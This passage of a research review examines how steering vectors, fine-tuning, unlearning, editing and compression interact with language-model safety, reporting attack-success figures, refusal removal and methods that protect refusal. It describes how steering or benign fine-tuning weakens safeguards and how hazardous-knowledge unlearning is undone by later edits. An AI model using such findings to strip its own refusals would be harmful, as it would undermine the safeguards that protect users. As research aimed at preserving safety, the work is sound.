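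where Π(g) is the part of g that lies in S. If S were the horizontal axis and g were (3, 4), the new step would be (0, 4). The step is then orthogonal to S, meaning at right angles to it, so the model can learn in every other direction while leaving the refusal features alone.

In the test, Llama 3 was fine-tuned on commonsense questions, sometimes with 10% harmful examples mixed in. The comparison method, LoRA, trains a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. The first two columns of numbers are for the data without harmful examples.

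| Version | Commonsense accuracy | AdvBench attack success | The same, with harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 45.8 | 0.8 | – |
| Ordinary LoRA | 80.8 | 2.9 | 55.2 |
| Protecting random features | 81.9 | 3.1 | 40.0 |
| Protecting refusal features | 82.7 | 0.6 | 4.0 |

The row for random features shows that the benefit came from the choice of features and not just from restricting the training. The method also worked on Qwen2.5 7B, where attack success after training with harmful examples fell from 14% to zero. The paper reports a 19-point gain in average accuracy over full fine-tuning, but its average for full fine-tuning doesn't match the individual scores. Recalculated from those scores, the gain is about six points.

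However, the repair was not applied to the truth steering that had caused the original problem. With protected fine-tuning, accuracy on a standard version of TruthfulQA rose only from 34.8% to 36.5%. Ordinary LoRA lowered it to 33.2% and also weakened refusal, so it did not trade one for the other. The repair shows that a model can learn a new task and keep refusing harmful requests, but it is unknown whether the model could also keep the 12-point gain in truthfulness from strong steering.

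### Side effects depend on the model and the method

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of combinations. They steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with five methods and measured the effects using 18 datasets. Some methods get the steering direction from the difference between the model's average activations on good and bad examples, while others use the direction in which activations vary most. Some methods then add that direction to the activations, and others remove it.

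The aim was to reduce hallucination, reduce bias or remove refusal. Removing refusal is an attack, not a safeguard. The researchers did not include adding refusal because it tends to make a model refuse everything.

Side effects were measured by squaring the changes in the other scores, averaging the squares and taking the square root. Changes of +3 and −4 points, for example, give 3.5. The table shows this figure in percentage points, followed in brackets by the share of the squared change that made the model worse.

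| Behaviour tested | Removing refusal | Reducing hallucination | Reducing bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | – | 0.8 (70%) | 0.7 (87%) |
| Hallucination | 3.2 (72%) | – | 2.2 (52%) |
| Bias | 2.8 (88%) | 2.9 (83%) | – |
| Social behaviour | 12.9 (99%) | 4.2 (62%) | 3.7 (67%) |
| Truthfulness and honesty | 6.6 (30%) | 3.1 (61%) | 3.1 (76%) |
| Moral judgement | 9.7 (92%) | 6.9 (90%) | 3.4 (93%) |
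| Reasoning | 0.9 (93%) | 1.1 (91%) | 0.8 (85%) |

Social behaviour, which covers things like flattering users, posing as human and trying to prolong a conversation, suffered most when the researchers removed refusal. Truthfulness and honesty mostly improved, the only case in the table where the benefits outweighed the harm. This fits Mahmoud and colleagues' trade-off in the reverse direction, but the truthfulness and honesty category also includes a test of whether a model distorts an opinion when rephrasing it, and the average doesn't show which test improved.

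In Siu and colleagues' tests, reducing hallucination changed refusal by less than one point, compared with 74 points in Mahmoud and colleagues' most extreme case. The strength of the steering probably explains much of the difference. Siu and colleagues rejected any steering that shifted the model's predictions on ordinary instructions by a KL divergence of more than 0.1, and Mahmoud and colleagues also saw little damage from gentle steering. In another set of runs, Siu and colleagues dropped this limit and steered only on prompts that resembled the target ones. Steering Llama to avoid contradicting the text it was given then left it partly willing to answer harmful requests, far more biased and worse at moral judgement.

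The same intervention could have very different effects in different models. Removing refusal made Llama's scores on explicit bias and moral judgement much worse but hardly affected Qwen's. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right.

Side effects also depended on the method, even with the same model and aim. Two methods made Llama invent fewer facts, but one also made it less likely to contradict a text it had been given, while the other made it more likely to. A developer therefore needs to know both the model and the method to look up the side effects of reducing hallucination.

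Bias was hard to reduce. Every method closed less than 20% of the gap to a perfect score, perhaps because the models already scored well. Improving one aspect of fairness could also worsen another. In Qwen, steering that reduced stereotyped guesses about people sometimes made the model agree more with openly toxic statements.

Of the 990 side effects that Siu and colleagues classified, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. Harmful changes made up 84% of the sum of squared changes, so the typical harmful change was nearly twice as large as the typical beneficial one. Some of the small changes may be noise, since several tests had only about 110 prompts and one different answer on them moves the score by almost a point.

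### Steering against hallucination can strengthen refusal

The experiments so far mostly steered finished models, but preventative steering is applied during fine-tuning. Suppose the clinic wants a model to learn from training notes that contain invented details, without learning to make things up. It adds a "hallucination vector" to the model's activations throughout training. Because the vector already pushes the model towards invention, training is less likely to build that habit into the weights. The clinic then removes the vector, ideally leaving a model that hasn't learned to make things up.

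Earlier work, including *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), examined how steering a finished model affects its safeguards. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) asked whether preventative steering has similar side effects. They fine-tuned three models on data chosen to encourage hallucination, while steering them at strengths from 0 to 3. They measured attack success on HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests.

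| Model | Attack success, no steering | Attack success, strength 3 | Hallucination score, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

Steering worked poorly at reducing hallucination, since all three models still had hallucination scores of at least 70%. But it cut attack success by 39 to 85 points. Most of that drop came at steering strengths up to 1.25, where hallucination scores were still above 96%.

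The fine-tuning itself may explain this result, before any steering. Tang and colleagues also trained the same models on data that encouraged sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. Without steering, attacks on these sycophancy-trained models succeeded only 8% of the time for Llama, 20% for the smaller Qwen and 48% for the larger one. Both fine-tuned versions of each model had the same starting point, so the hallucination data must have left refusal much weaker than the sycophancy data did. Perhaps training on confident, made-up answers teaches a model to answer everything, including requests it should refuse.

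Preventative steering may therefore have preserved the models' tendency to refuse more than it strengthened it. Tang and colleagues didn't measure attack success in the original models, so we can't tell how much of their original caution survived.

This also helps explain the apparent contradiction with Mahmoud and colleagues. They pushed a finished, cautious model away from its normal behaviour, whereas Tang and colleagues protected a model from bad training data. The two groups may also define hallucination differently. A model can correct a common misconception by stating the right fact, but to stop inventing facts it often has to answer "I don't know". If the two kinds of refusal share a direction, reducing invented facts in this way could well make a model more cautious in general.

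Sycophancy steering had mixed effects on safety. In Llama, it raised attack success on HarmBench from 8.2% to 11.9% but lowered compliance with XSTest's unsafe prompts from 8.5% to about 6.5%. In the larger Qwen, attack success on HarmBench showed no net change, while compliance on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. In every model, at least one safety test improved while another worsened. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be noise, but missing the 17-point rise would be a serious problem.

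This effect would not have shown up on a test of general ability, since scores on MMLU, a broad exam, varied by at most 2.1 points as the steering strength changed. Siu and colleagues likewise found that reasoning barely changed while other behaviours did. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025), unlearning that targeted one category of refusals in Qwen2.5 7B cut the refusal rate in that category from 98% to 18%. Refusals also fell from 100% to 62% on prompts about bias and from 32% to 25% on prompts about privacy, but the MMLU score fell only from 71.7% to 71.5%.

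Low attack success isn't enough to judge a model by, because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly. Tang and colleagues report compliance only on unsafe prompts, so some of the improvement could come from the model refusing more prompts in general, including harmless ones. *aiXamine*, which compared more than 120 models, found that stronger safety enforcement tends to come with more refusals of harmless prompts.

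### Why single changes don't reveal the combined cost

Side effects are common, as Meng and colleagues also found. But a clinic that wants a truthful, harmless and fair assistant will probably make several changes to the same model, and it can't predict the result by adding up their separate side effects. To measure how two changes interact, a researcher needs four versions of the model: the original, one with only the first change, one with only the second, and one with both.

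Mahmoud and colleagues tested two fine-tuning changes separately and together, although one of them was harmful training data and not a second requirement. With ordinary LoRA, the attack success rate was 2.9%. Adding harmful examples alone raised it by 52.3 points, and protecting refusal alone lowered it by 2.3 points. The sum of these effects predicts a rate of 52.9% with both changes, but the measured rate was 4.0%. Tests on clean data alone would have made the protection seem nearly useless.

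Two changes can also interfere with each other. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), applying two steering vectors at once weakened the intended traits by at least 15%. One trait often dominated the other, and many outputs were somewhat incoherent. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) attributes such failures largely to poor choices of layer and strength. With better choices, its vectors for output language, conciseness and jailbreaking combined reliably and worked best together when they were close to orthogonal.

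Few experiments of this kind combine the requirements a clinic would care about. In *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025) steer models to be more truthful, less biased and less toxic at the same time, using a method designed to keep the steering directions separate. *Defenses at Odds* (2026) comes closer to the clinic's problem. It covers two defences each for safety, privacy and fairness, and focuses on how they conflict. But its privacy defences use unlearning, so it can't show what happens when a developer steers or fine-tunes a model trained with differential privacy.

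## Can training be arranged so that the requirements do not interfere?

One change to a model can damage another because both act on the same weights. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to train a model for one requirement without disturbing what it has learned about the others, and most of these methods start from gradients.

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps. Each objective's gradient is the direction in which a small step raises that objective's score fastest. If two gradients are more than 90 degrees apart, a small step along one lowers the other objective's score, so the objectives conflict at that point in training.

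Suppose the gradients for harmlessness and truthfulness, g₁ and g₂, each have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart, so g₁ · g₂ = cos 120° = −½. A very small step changes an objective by approximately the step's dot product with that objective's gradient. Per unit of step length, moving along g₁ therefore improves harmlessness by 1 and reduces truthfulness by ½. Moving along g₁ + g₂, which also has length 1, improves each by 1 − ½ = ½, half of what it would gain from a step along its own gradient.

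The clinic could instead subtract the part of g₂ that works against g₁:

g₂′ = g₂ − (g₂ · g₁)g₁ = g₂ + ½g₁.

This is the same kind of projection that Mahmoud and colleagues used to protect refusal. The new step is at right angles to g₁, so it leaves harmlessness unchanged to first order, and it improves truthfulness by 1 − ¼ = ¾.

But projection protects only one of the two objectives. If the clinic takes the step g₁ and then g₂′, harmlessness gains 1 but truthfulness gains only ¼, because the first step had already reduced it by ½. The total gain is 1.25, compared with 1 for the plain sum, but the combined step is 32% longer. At equal length, its total gain would be about 0.94. Projection mostly determines which objective the conflict harms. *NeuronGuard* (2026), a method for keeping a model safe while a user fine-tunes it, found conflicting gradients in a large fraction of training steps,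 and picks at random which gradient to correct each time.

### Putting a price on violations

The simplest way to train for several requirements is to reward each one and maximise a weighted sum, but the developer has to guess the weights in advance. The requirements can also interfere in the reward model, which scores the answers. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) found in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* that reward models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness often did worse than models trained on one of them.

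Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps the two apart. As *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) summarises it, one model scores helpfulness and another scores harm. Training maximises helpfulness, with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, on condition that the average harm score stays below a limit. In practice, it maximises

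helpfulness − λ · (harm − limit).

The multiplier λ rises while average harm is above the limit and falls towards zero when harm is below it, so the developer chooses a limit instead of a weight. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats this as the standard formulation.

The method extends to any number of constraints, with a multiplier for each, as in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026). A formula in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) shows how the constraints affect each other. If β is the strength of the penalty for drifting, a small increase in the multiplier for constraint j changes the average score on constraint i by

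Cov(score i, score j) / β

per unit of increase. The covariance is over the model's possible answers to a prompt, averaged over prompts. If fairer answers also tend to be less harmful, a higher price on unfairness reduces harm as well. If they tend to be more harmful, the price on harm has to rise too, and the constraints compound.

In a small experiment in the same work, a model chose between two ready-made answers. Training maximised safety while requiring an average helpfulness score of at least −0.647. Helpfulness rose from −0.887 to −0.648 and safety from −1.900 to −1.603, so the starting model had room to improve on both.

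A limit on average harm can still allow individual answers to be harmful. If a harmful answer scores +10, a harmless one scores −1, and the limit is 0, one answer in 11 can be harmful. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) adds that the theory behind multipliers guarantees the limit only for an average over the models produced during training, and that this average is impractical to build for large models. It proposes a fixed penalty instead, but this also controls only average harm.

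### Keeping updates at right angles

Orthogonal methods are meant to keep training for one requirement from changing a model's weights along directions that matter for another. In *OrthAlign*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained two models, based on Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, for harmlessness, then helpfulness, then truthfulness. After the harmlessness stage, their method breaks the change in each weight matrix into separate directions and ranks them by strength. The next stage can change the weights only along the weakest directions.

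A weak direction may become important once training strengthens it. The method therefore temporarily raises the weakest directions to the average strength of the strongest and measures how much this changes the model's reward on safety prompts. It opens as many directions to training as it can while keeping that change within a set tolerance.

The table shows the percentages for Llama 3 with one of the two datasets. DPO is the ordinary method here. KnOTS, which merges separately trained models, had the best average of the seven competing methods.

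| Training | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Truthfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 46.7 | 50.0 | 53.4 | 50.0 |
| Ordinary DPO | 51.9 | 72.9 | 66.5 | 63.8 |
| KnOTS | 87.1 | 59.6 | 63.7 | 70.1 |
| OrthAlign | 91.3 | 68.8 | 67.7 | 76.0 |

Across both models and both datasets, OrthAlign's average over the three scores was 3 to 6 points above the best competitor's. Lin and colleagues also quote gains of 9 to 17 points, but those add the three scores together. OrthAlign kept far more harmlessness than ordinary DPO, but here it lost four points of helpfulness.

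The directions still interfere. In a separate test, harmlessness fell from 93.8% with 12 directions open to 81.3% with 26, while helpfulness barely changed beyond 14. If the directions were independent, opening more of them wouldn't have reduced harmlessness. The mathematical guarantee doesn't rule out interference either, because as printed it limits how far the safety score can rise, while the method needs a limit on how far it can fall.

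Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, reverse the roles and protect a model's general abilities during safety training. Their method works as follows:

1. Compute one gradient from about 200 examples of helpful answers and another from about 200 examples about truthfulness.
2. Subtract from each safety gradient whatever part lies in the plane of those two gradients.
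3. Recompute the plane every few steps, because the gradients change as the model does.

They compared this with ordinary safety training, averaging the trained model's weights with the original model's, LoRA (which trains a small add-on), and mixing in 10,000 general examples. The table shows scores for Llama 3.1 8B after fine-tuning on safe answers followed by DPO. Higher scores are better throughout.

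| Test | Original | Ordinary safety training | With general examples | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject (safety) | 56.6 | 99.9 | 75.7 | 94.5 |
| WildChat (safety) | 15.8 | 59.4 | 17.6 | 45.8 |
| Stereotypes | 89.9 | 72.6 | 94.4 | 88.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 67.3 | 43.3 | 59.2 | 57.7 |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 1.9 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 3.3 |

Projection recovered roughly as much ability as mixing in general examples and kept much more safety. It also reversed most of the damage on the stereotype test, although the protected plane did not include stereotypes. The 14 points lost on WildChat show that some conflict remained.

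The average score that Sun and colleagues report makes the gains look broader than they are. It is the mean of the relative changes on ten tests. It rose from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama and from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen2.5 7B. SimpleQA alone, where all the scores are below 5%, accounts for 7.5 of Qwen's 8.8 points and more than all of Llama's gain. The improvement in following instructions is better evidence. Ordinary safety training cut Qwen's instruction-following score from 64.3% to 51.9%, while projection kept it at 64.0%.

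### Is the conflict confined to a few attention heads?

Applying the same rule to every weight may be wasteful if only some parts of the model conflict. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, gave each attention head a conflict score before any safety training. They started with

(1 − cosine of the angle between the safety and utility gradients) / 2,

which is 0 for gradients in the same direction, 1 for opposite ones and 0.75 for the 120-degree example. They then switched the head off to see how much the model's general ability and its refusals depended on it. Heads that mattered more for ability got a higher score, and heads that mattered more for refusal got a lower one.

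They trained different quarters of the heads for safety, using LoRA throughout. Each cell shows average general ability, then average safety.

| Heads trained | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 / 67.2 | 76.9 / 57.3 | 35.5 / 50.1 |
| All | 36.8 / 90.6 | 49.9 / 88.7 | 26.1 / 73.0 |
| Random quarter | 57.8 / 94.4 | 70.5 / 78.6 | 30.9 / 66.1 |
| Highest-conflict quarter | 56.0 / 91.8 | 54.8 / 77.3 | 19.3 / 70.2 |
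| Lowest-conflict quarter | 61.3 / 92.6 | 73.3 / 81.5 | 32.5 / 65.1 |

In Qwen and Mistral, training the highest-conflict heads did much more damage than training random ones, which supports the claim that the conflict is concentrated. In Llama, the difference was less than two points. Most of the practical benefit came from training fewer heads, since training a random quarter of them recovered most of the lost ability in Llama and Qwen. Choosing the lowest-conflict heads added only two to four points, and it left Qwen and Mistral seven or eight points less safe than training all the heads.

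Cai and colleagues also tried PCGrad, an established projection method, on all the heads. In Llama, it raised general ability from 36.8 to 59.7 with almost no loss of safety. In Qwen, ability rose by 24 points but safety fell by 12, and in Mistral, ability rose by 13 points but safety fell by 14.

### Repairing a steering vector

The same idea works on a finished model. Steering vectors can weaken refusal even when their purpose has nothing to do with safety, as in the earlier test with shorter answers. The same study, *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026), found that deleting one direction from the vector removes most of this damage. If v is the steering vector and r a direction of length 1, the corrected vector is

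v − (r · v)r,

rescaled to its original length.

Using the direction already known to control refusal as r helped little. Li and Kasneci instead learned r from the model's behaviour by searching for the direction whose removal best restored refusals. They used one multiplier to preserve the steering's intended effect and another to prevent extra refusals of harmless requests.

They tested vectors for corrigibility (accepting correction), power-seeking and self-awareness against seven kinds of attack. The table shows the average attack success rate in percent.

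| Model | No steering | Steering | Known refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

The corrected vectors kept 88% to 113% of the intended effect on average. Compared with the original vectors, they raised false refusals by at most about four points, even on harmless prompts chosen to look dangerous. Both multipliers were necessary. Without them, false refusals in one Llama test rose by 50 points. Removing more than one direction didn't help overall.

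This is the most convincing of the four repairs because it brought safety close to or above its original level, and the researchers checked whether the model was simply refusing everything. It may not work for every vector. The researchers did not steer truthfulness, so we don't know whether the same correction would work on the truth steering that made Llama comply with harmful requests.

### Right angles in the weights, interference in behaviour

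Two training updates can be orthogonal and still interfere. Suppose a model refuses a request when two internal warning signals add up to at least 1, and each signal is at 0.8. One update lowers the first signal by 0.4, and another lowers the second by 0.4. With either update alone, the total is 1.2 and the model still refuses. With both, the total is 0.8 and the model complies. The updates are orthogonal because they change different parameters, but they interfere because refusal depends on the sum of the two signals.

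Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, tested this with an image generator. They trained an add-on for each of 30 subjects and combined them in pairs. One method forced the add-ons' outputs to be orthogonal by letting each use a different random half of the available slots. Another also switched off a random half of each add-on's output, but allowed the remaining halves to overlap. People asked which images showed both subjects better chose the orthogonal version over the overlapping one only 52.7% of the time. They chose images made by adding the full add-ons together over the orthogonal version 81.3% of the time, mainly because switching off outputs made the images worse.

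Near-orthogonality is also too common to explain much about interference. Two random directions in a space of a billion weights are typically almost orthogonal, with a cosine of about 0.00003. *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (2026) studies add-ons that are nearly orthogonal without being trained to be, and separately tests whether they interfere in use.

This casts doubt on an explanation in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). They found that safety training with LoRA cut attack success on Llama 3.1 8B from 18.3% to 0.45% and lowered its MMLU score by only one point. They attribute this to LoRA's changes being largely orthogonal to the model's existing weights. But in Sun and colleagues' experiments, LoRA cut the same model's instruction-following score from 67.3% to 16.8%, and in Cai and colleagues' it cut accuracy on school arithmetic from 87.4%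 to 20.8%. The data and settings differed, so LoRA may well preserve abilities in some cases, but it evidently doesn't in general.

It isn't even clear that safety has directions of its own. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, fine-tuned five models on a mixture of mathematics and harmful examples, then removed the part of the change that lay along the main directions of the models' earlier alignment training. Harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together, and removing random directions reduced harmfulness about as much. OrthAlign gets its directions in a similar way, but it may do better because it projects every step instead of the finished change, so later steps can make progress along the remaining directions.

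### Why a safe direction can stop being safe

A gradient describes only the next small step. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how training that starts at right angles to the directions that affect safety can curve towards them. For example, suppose a model has two weights, x and y, and only changes in y affect safety. Fine-tuning starts from x = y = 0 and minimises the loss −x(1 + y). The first step changes only x. Once x is above zero, increasing y also lowers the loss, so training starts to change y. After a short time t, x is about t and y is about t²/2.

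If the damage to safety grows with the square of y, it grows with the fourth power of the training time t, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this for models that meet certain conditions. Their experiments support one of those conditions, that safety is especially sensitive to a few directions, but don't measure the curvature or test the fourth-power law.

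Sun and colleagues' results fit this account. When they recomputed the protected plane every five steps during DPO, Qwen scored 3.35% on SimpleQA, about the same as before training. When they computed it only once, the score was 1.50%, no better than without projection.

Avoiding conflicting gradients at the start isn't enough to preserve safety either. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmless examples. With random examples, attack success rose from at most 6% to between 63% and 83%. With the examples that conflicted least with safety, it still reached 53% to 71%. However, ten safety examples brought it back to zero. A clinic might therefore do better to retest and repair its assistant after each change than to rely on a method meant to prevent interference.

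### What no training method can reconcile

If no model can satisfy two constraints together, better training can't help. In the earlier case where no answer was both valid and harmless, any gain in one pass rate is an equal loss in the other. The two gradients point in opposite directions, so projecting the second to remove its conflict with the first leaves nothing of it. With multipliers, at least one constraint stays violated and the multipliers keep growing. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) proves that its training method approaches a point where no small step improves every objective, but a model at such a point can still violate all the limits a developer cares about.

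However, conflicting gradients show a conflict between the objectives only at the current weights, so a model with different weights might still satisfy both.

The main experiments on these four methods cover harmlessness, helpfulness, truthfulness and general ability, plus one test of stereotypes. None of them measures privacy. Differential privacy would need different treatment because it is a property of the training process and has no gradient to follow.

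Projection should be compatible with private training. If the clinic adds the required noise to each gradient and then projects the result using directions computed from public data, the projection is post-processing, so the privacy guarantee still holds. If the clinic computes the directions from patients' notes, it needs to add noise to the directions too.

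## Does the order matter when unlearning, editing and compression are applied to one model?

A clinic that keeps its assistant for years will change it many times. It might correct a dose after new guidance, delete the notes of a patient who has withdrawn consent, and shrink the model to fit on its own computers. If the result depends on the order of these changes, a single number can't describe how much meeting two requirements together degrades the model.

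Knowledge editing replaces particular facts in a trained model. A developer can fine-tune a few layers on the new answers, train a LoRA adapter, or use MEMIT, a method that calculates the weight changes needed to insert a batch of facts.

Compression reduces the resources needed to run a model. Pruning sets some of its weights to zero, and quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, often 4 instead of 16.

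There are several unlearning methods. Gradient ascent reverses training so that unwanted text becomes less likely with every step, but it can ruin the model because it has no built-in stopping point. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on text the model should retain. Representation misdirection (RMU) scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text while keeping its activations on other text steady.

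### Two measures of how changes combine

Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, tested 417 combinations of unlearning, editing and compression. They used three editing methods, three unlearning methods and four compression methods, two for pruning (Wanda and SparseGPT) and two for quantisation (GPTQ and AWQ). Most tests used Llama 3 8B, and some used Mistral 7B Instruct and Yi 1.5 9B Chat, all of which are now old models.

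They edited facts in batches of 50 and scored how closely the model's answers matched the new facts. They measured unlearning with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge useful for biological and cyber attacks, where guessing scores 25%. They measured general ability with MMLU, the broad exam.

If a score is s₁ with the changes in one order and s₂ in the other, the two measures are

order-free error = 1 − max(s₁, s₂)

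order sensitivity = |s₁ − s₂|.

For example, editing Llama with MEMIT and then pruning 25% of its weights with Wanda gave an edit success of 70.1%, while pruning first gave 94.6%, so the order-free error is 0.05 and the order sensitivity is 0.24. The paper's printed formula for order-free error takes the minimum of the two scores, which would give 0.30, but its text and tables use the better order. On WMDP, where lower accuracy is better, the tables list the lower of the two accuracies instead of an error, so the ideal value is about 0.25.

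This example is less typical than it looks. The order sensitivity of the same pair was 0.00 in Mistral and 0.01 in Yi. Even in Llama, pruning 35% of the weights after editing left edit success at 85%, higher than after pruning 25%, so the 70% figure may be specific to one setting.

### Compression with editing or unlearning

The table shows some of the results for Llama, in percent, with 25% pruning or 4-bit quantisation. Higher is better for edits and lower is better for hazardous knowledge.

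| Pair | Score | Compress last | Compress first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned edits, Wanda | Edit success | 96 | 99 |
| LoRA edits, AWQ | Edit success | 91 | 100 |
| LoRA edits, GPTQ | Edit success | 58 | 21 |
| Fine-tuned edits, GPTQ | Edit success | 79 | 44 |
| RMU, AWQ | Hazardous knowledge | 29 | 27 |
| RMU, GPTQ | Hazardous knowledge | 27 | 45 |
| Gradient difference, Wanda | Hazardous knowledge | 35 | 52 |
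| Gradient difference, SparseGPT | Hazardous knowledge | 27 | 50 |

No order is best for every pair of interventions. Compressing first was usually better for editing but often made unlearning less effective, and one compression method, GPTQ, damaged edits in either order. Researchers usually have to decompress a model before changing it, so "compress first" in these tests generally means compressing twice, which may explain some of the damage.

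Heavy compression can also look like successful unlearning. Pruning 65% of the weights with Wanda, with no other intervention, cut the WMDP score to 26%, but it also cut the MMLU score to 23%, below random guessing.

### Editing with unlearning

Editing corrects facts and unlearning removes hazardous ones, so combining them comes closest to testing the validity and harmlessness requirements together. For this pair, the experiment includes all four versions of the model needed to calculate an interaction. All figures are percentages for Llama.

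| Changes, in order | Edit success | Hazardous knowledge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 58 | 62 |
| MEMIT | 89 | 57 | 61 |
| LoRA edits | 100 | 56 | 61 |
| Gradient difference | 2 | 26 | 52 |
| MEMIT, gradient difference | 53 | 26 | 36 |
| Gradient difference, MEMIT | 93 | 28 | 58 |
| LoRA edits, gradient difference | 44 | 30 | 45 |
| Gradient difference, LoRA edits | 100 | 54 | 59 |
| RMU | 2 | 29 | 57 |
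| LoRA edits, RMU | 100 | 30 | 52 |
| RMU, LoRA edits | 100 | 29 | 56 |

The order determines whether editing with MEMIT and unlearning with gradient difference lower MMLU by more or less than the sum of their separate effects. Alone, MEMIT lowers MMLU by 1 point and gradient difference by 10, for a sum of 11. Editing first and unlearning second lowers it by 26 points, 15 more than the sum. The reverse order lowers it by only 4 points, which is 7 less than the sum, apparently because editing repaired some of the damage from unlearning.

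Adding 50 ordinary facts with LoRA after gradient-difference unlearning raised the hazardous-knowledge score from 26% to 54%, almost its level before unlearning. This contradicts Kolbeinsson and colleagues' claim that editing doesn't disrupt forgetting, from which they exclude gradient ascent.

Their measures also make this pair look better than it is. The order-free error is 0.00 for edits and 0.30 for hazardous knowledge (WMDP), both close to ideal. But neither order achieves both, because the good edit score comes from unlearning first and the good WMDP score from editing first.

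RMU combined much better with editing. With all three editing methods and in both orders, edit success was at least 96% and the WMDP score was at most 32%. RMU had changed layer 3 and MEMIT layers 4 to 8, so the researchers also tried having both methods change the same layers, and the results were nearly the same. As with orthogonal updates, keeping changes in separate parts of the model doesn't seem to explain the lack of interference.

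### All three changes

The researchers then applied Wanda, MEMIT and RMU in all six possible orders. In the original Llama 3 8B, edit success ranged from 93.0% to 99.5%, and remaining hazardous knowledge ranged from 27.6% to 31.3%. In the version trained to follow instructions, the order with the highest edit success (99.1%) left the most hazardous knowledge (34.7%), and the order with the lowest edit success (74.8%) left the least (26.3%).

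Good orders for pairs of methods didn't produce a good order for all three. In the tests of pairs, Wanda worked better before MEMIT, and RMU worked better before Wanda. Following both rules gives the order RMU, Wanda, MEMIT, which had the lowest edit success and the lowest MMLU score of the six possible orders in the original model.

The paper recommends compressing first, unlearning next and editing last, but there is little evidence for this as a general rule. In the original model, this order gave 99.2% edit success and 30.8% on WMDP, where lower is better. Editing first, then pruning, then unlearning did slightly better on both, at 99.5% and 27.6%, but scored 1.7 points lower on MMLU.

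### One deletion after another

Patients withdraw consent at different times, so a model may have to unlearn repeatedly, and these deletions can also interfere with one another. In *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025) made a model forget five sets of invented facts in sequence, and separately made fresh copies forget one set each. At a similar level of forgetting, a deletion in the sequence reduced general ability more than the same deletion in a fresh copy, and the gap grew over the sequence. Successive deletions therefore have a positive interaction in the loss of general ability.

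The researchers found that early deletions had already weakened the model's memory of data due for deletion later, so unlearning that data at the usual strength went too far. In a simple yes-or-no model, each step of gradient ascent lowers the log-odds of an answer in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the answer's current probability. The step is proportional to 0.1 when p is 90%, but it is five times as large if an earlier, related deletion has already lowered p to 50%. Their method, ALKN, compensates by unlearning partly forgotten data more gently.

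Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, extended the sequence to 300 requests covering invented personal, copyrighted and harmful text. They compared each result with a model that had never seen the deleted text. If F measures how well the unlearned model reproduces some text and F₀ is the same measure for the comparison model, the score is

1 − |F/F₀ − 1|,

or zero if that is negative. The table shows Llama 3 8B after all 300 requests. NPO is a gentler form of gradient ascent, and the KL penalty keeps the model's predictions on other text close to the original.

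| Method | Match on deleted text | Match on kept text | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the deleted text | 1.00 | 1.00 | 66.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 24.4 |
| NPO | 0.12 | 0.09 | 58.4 |
| NPO with KL penalty | 0.59 | 0.60 | 61.2 |
| ALKN | 0.60 | 0.62 | 62.2 |
| FIT | 0.73 | 0.71 | 65.6 |

For each request, FIT skips text that repeats earlier requests, chooses a milder or harsher method, and changes only a quarter of the layers. After 60 requests it scored 0.90 and 0.88, so it slowed the decline without stopping it. Choosing the method mattered most, since without that step the match on kept text fell to 0.07.

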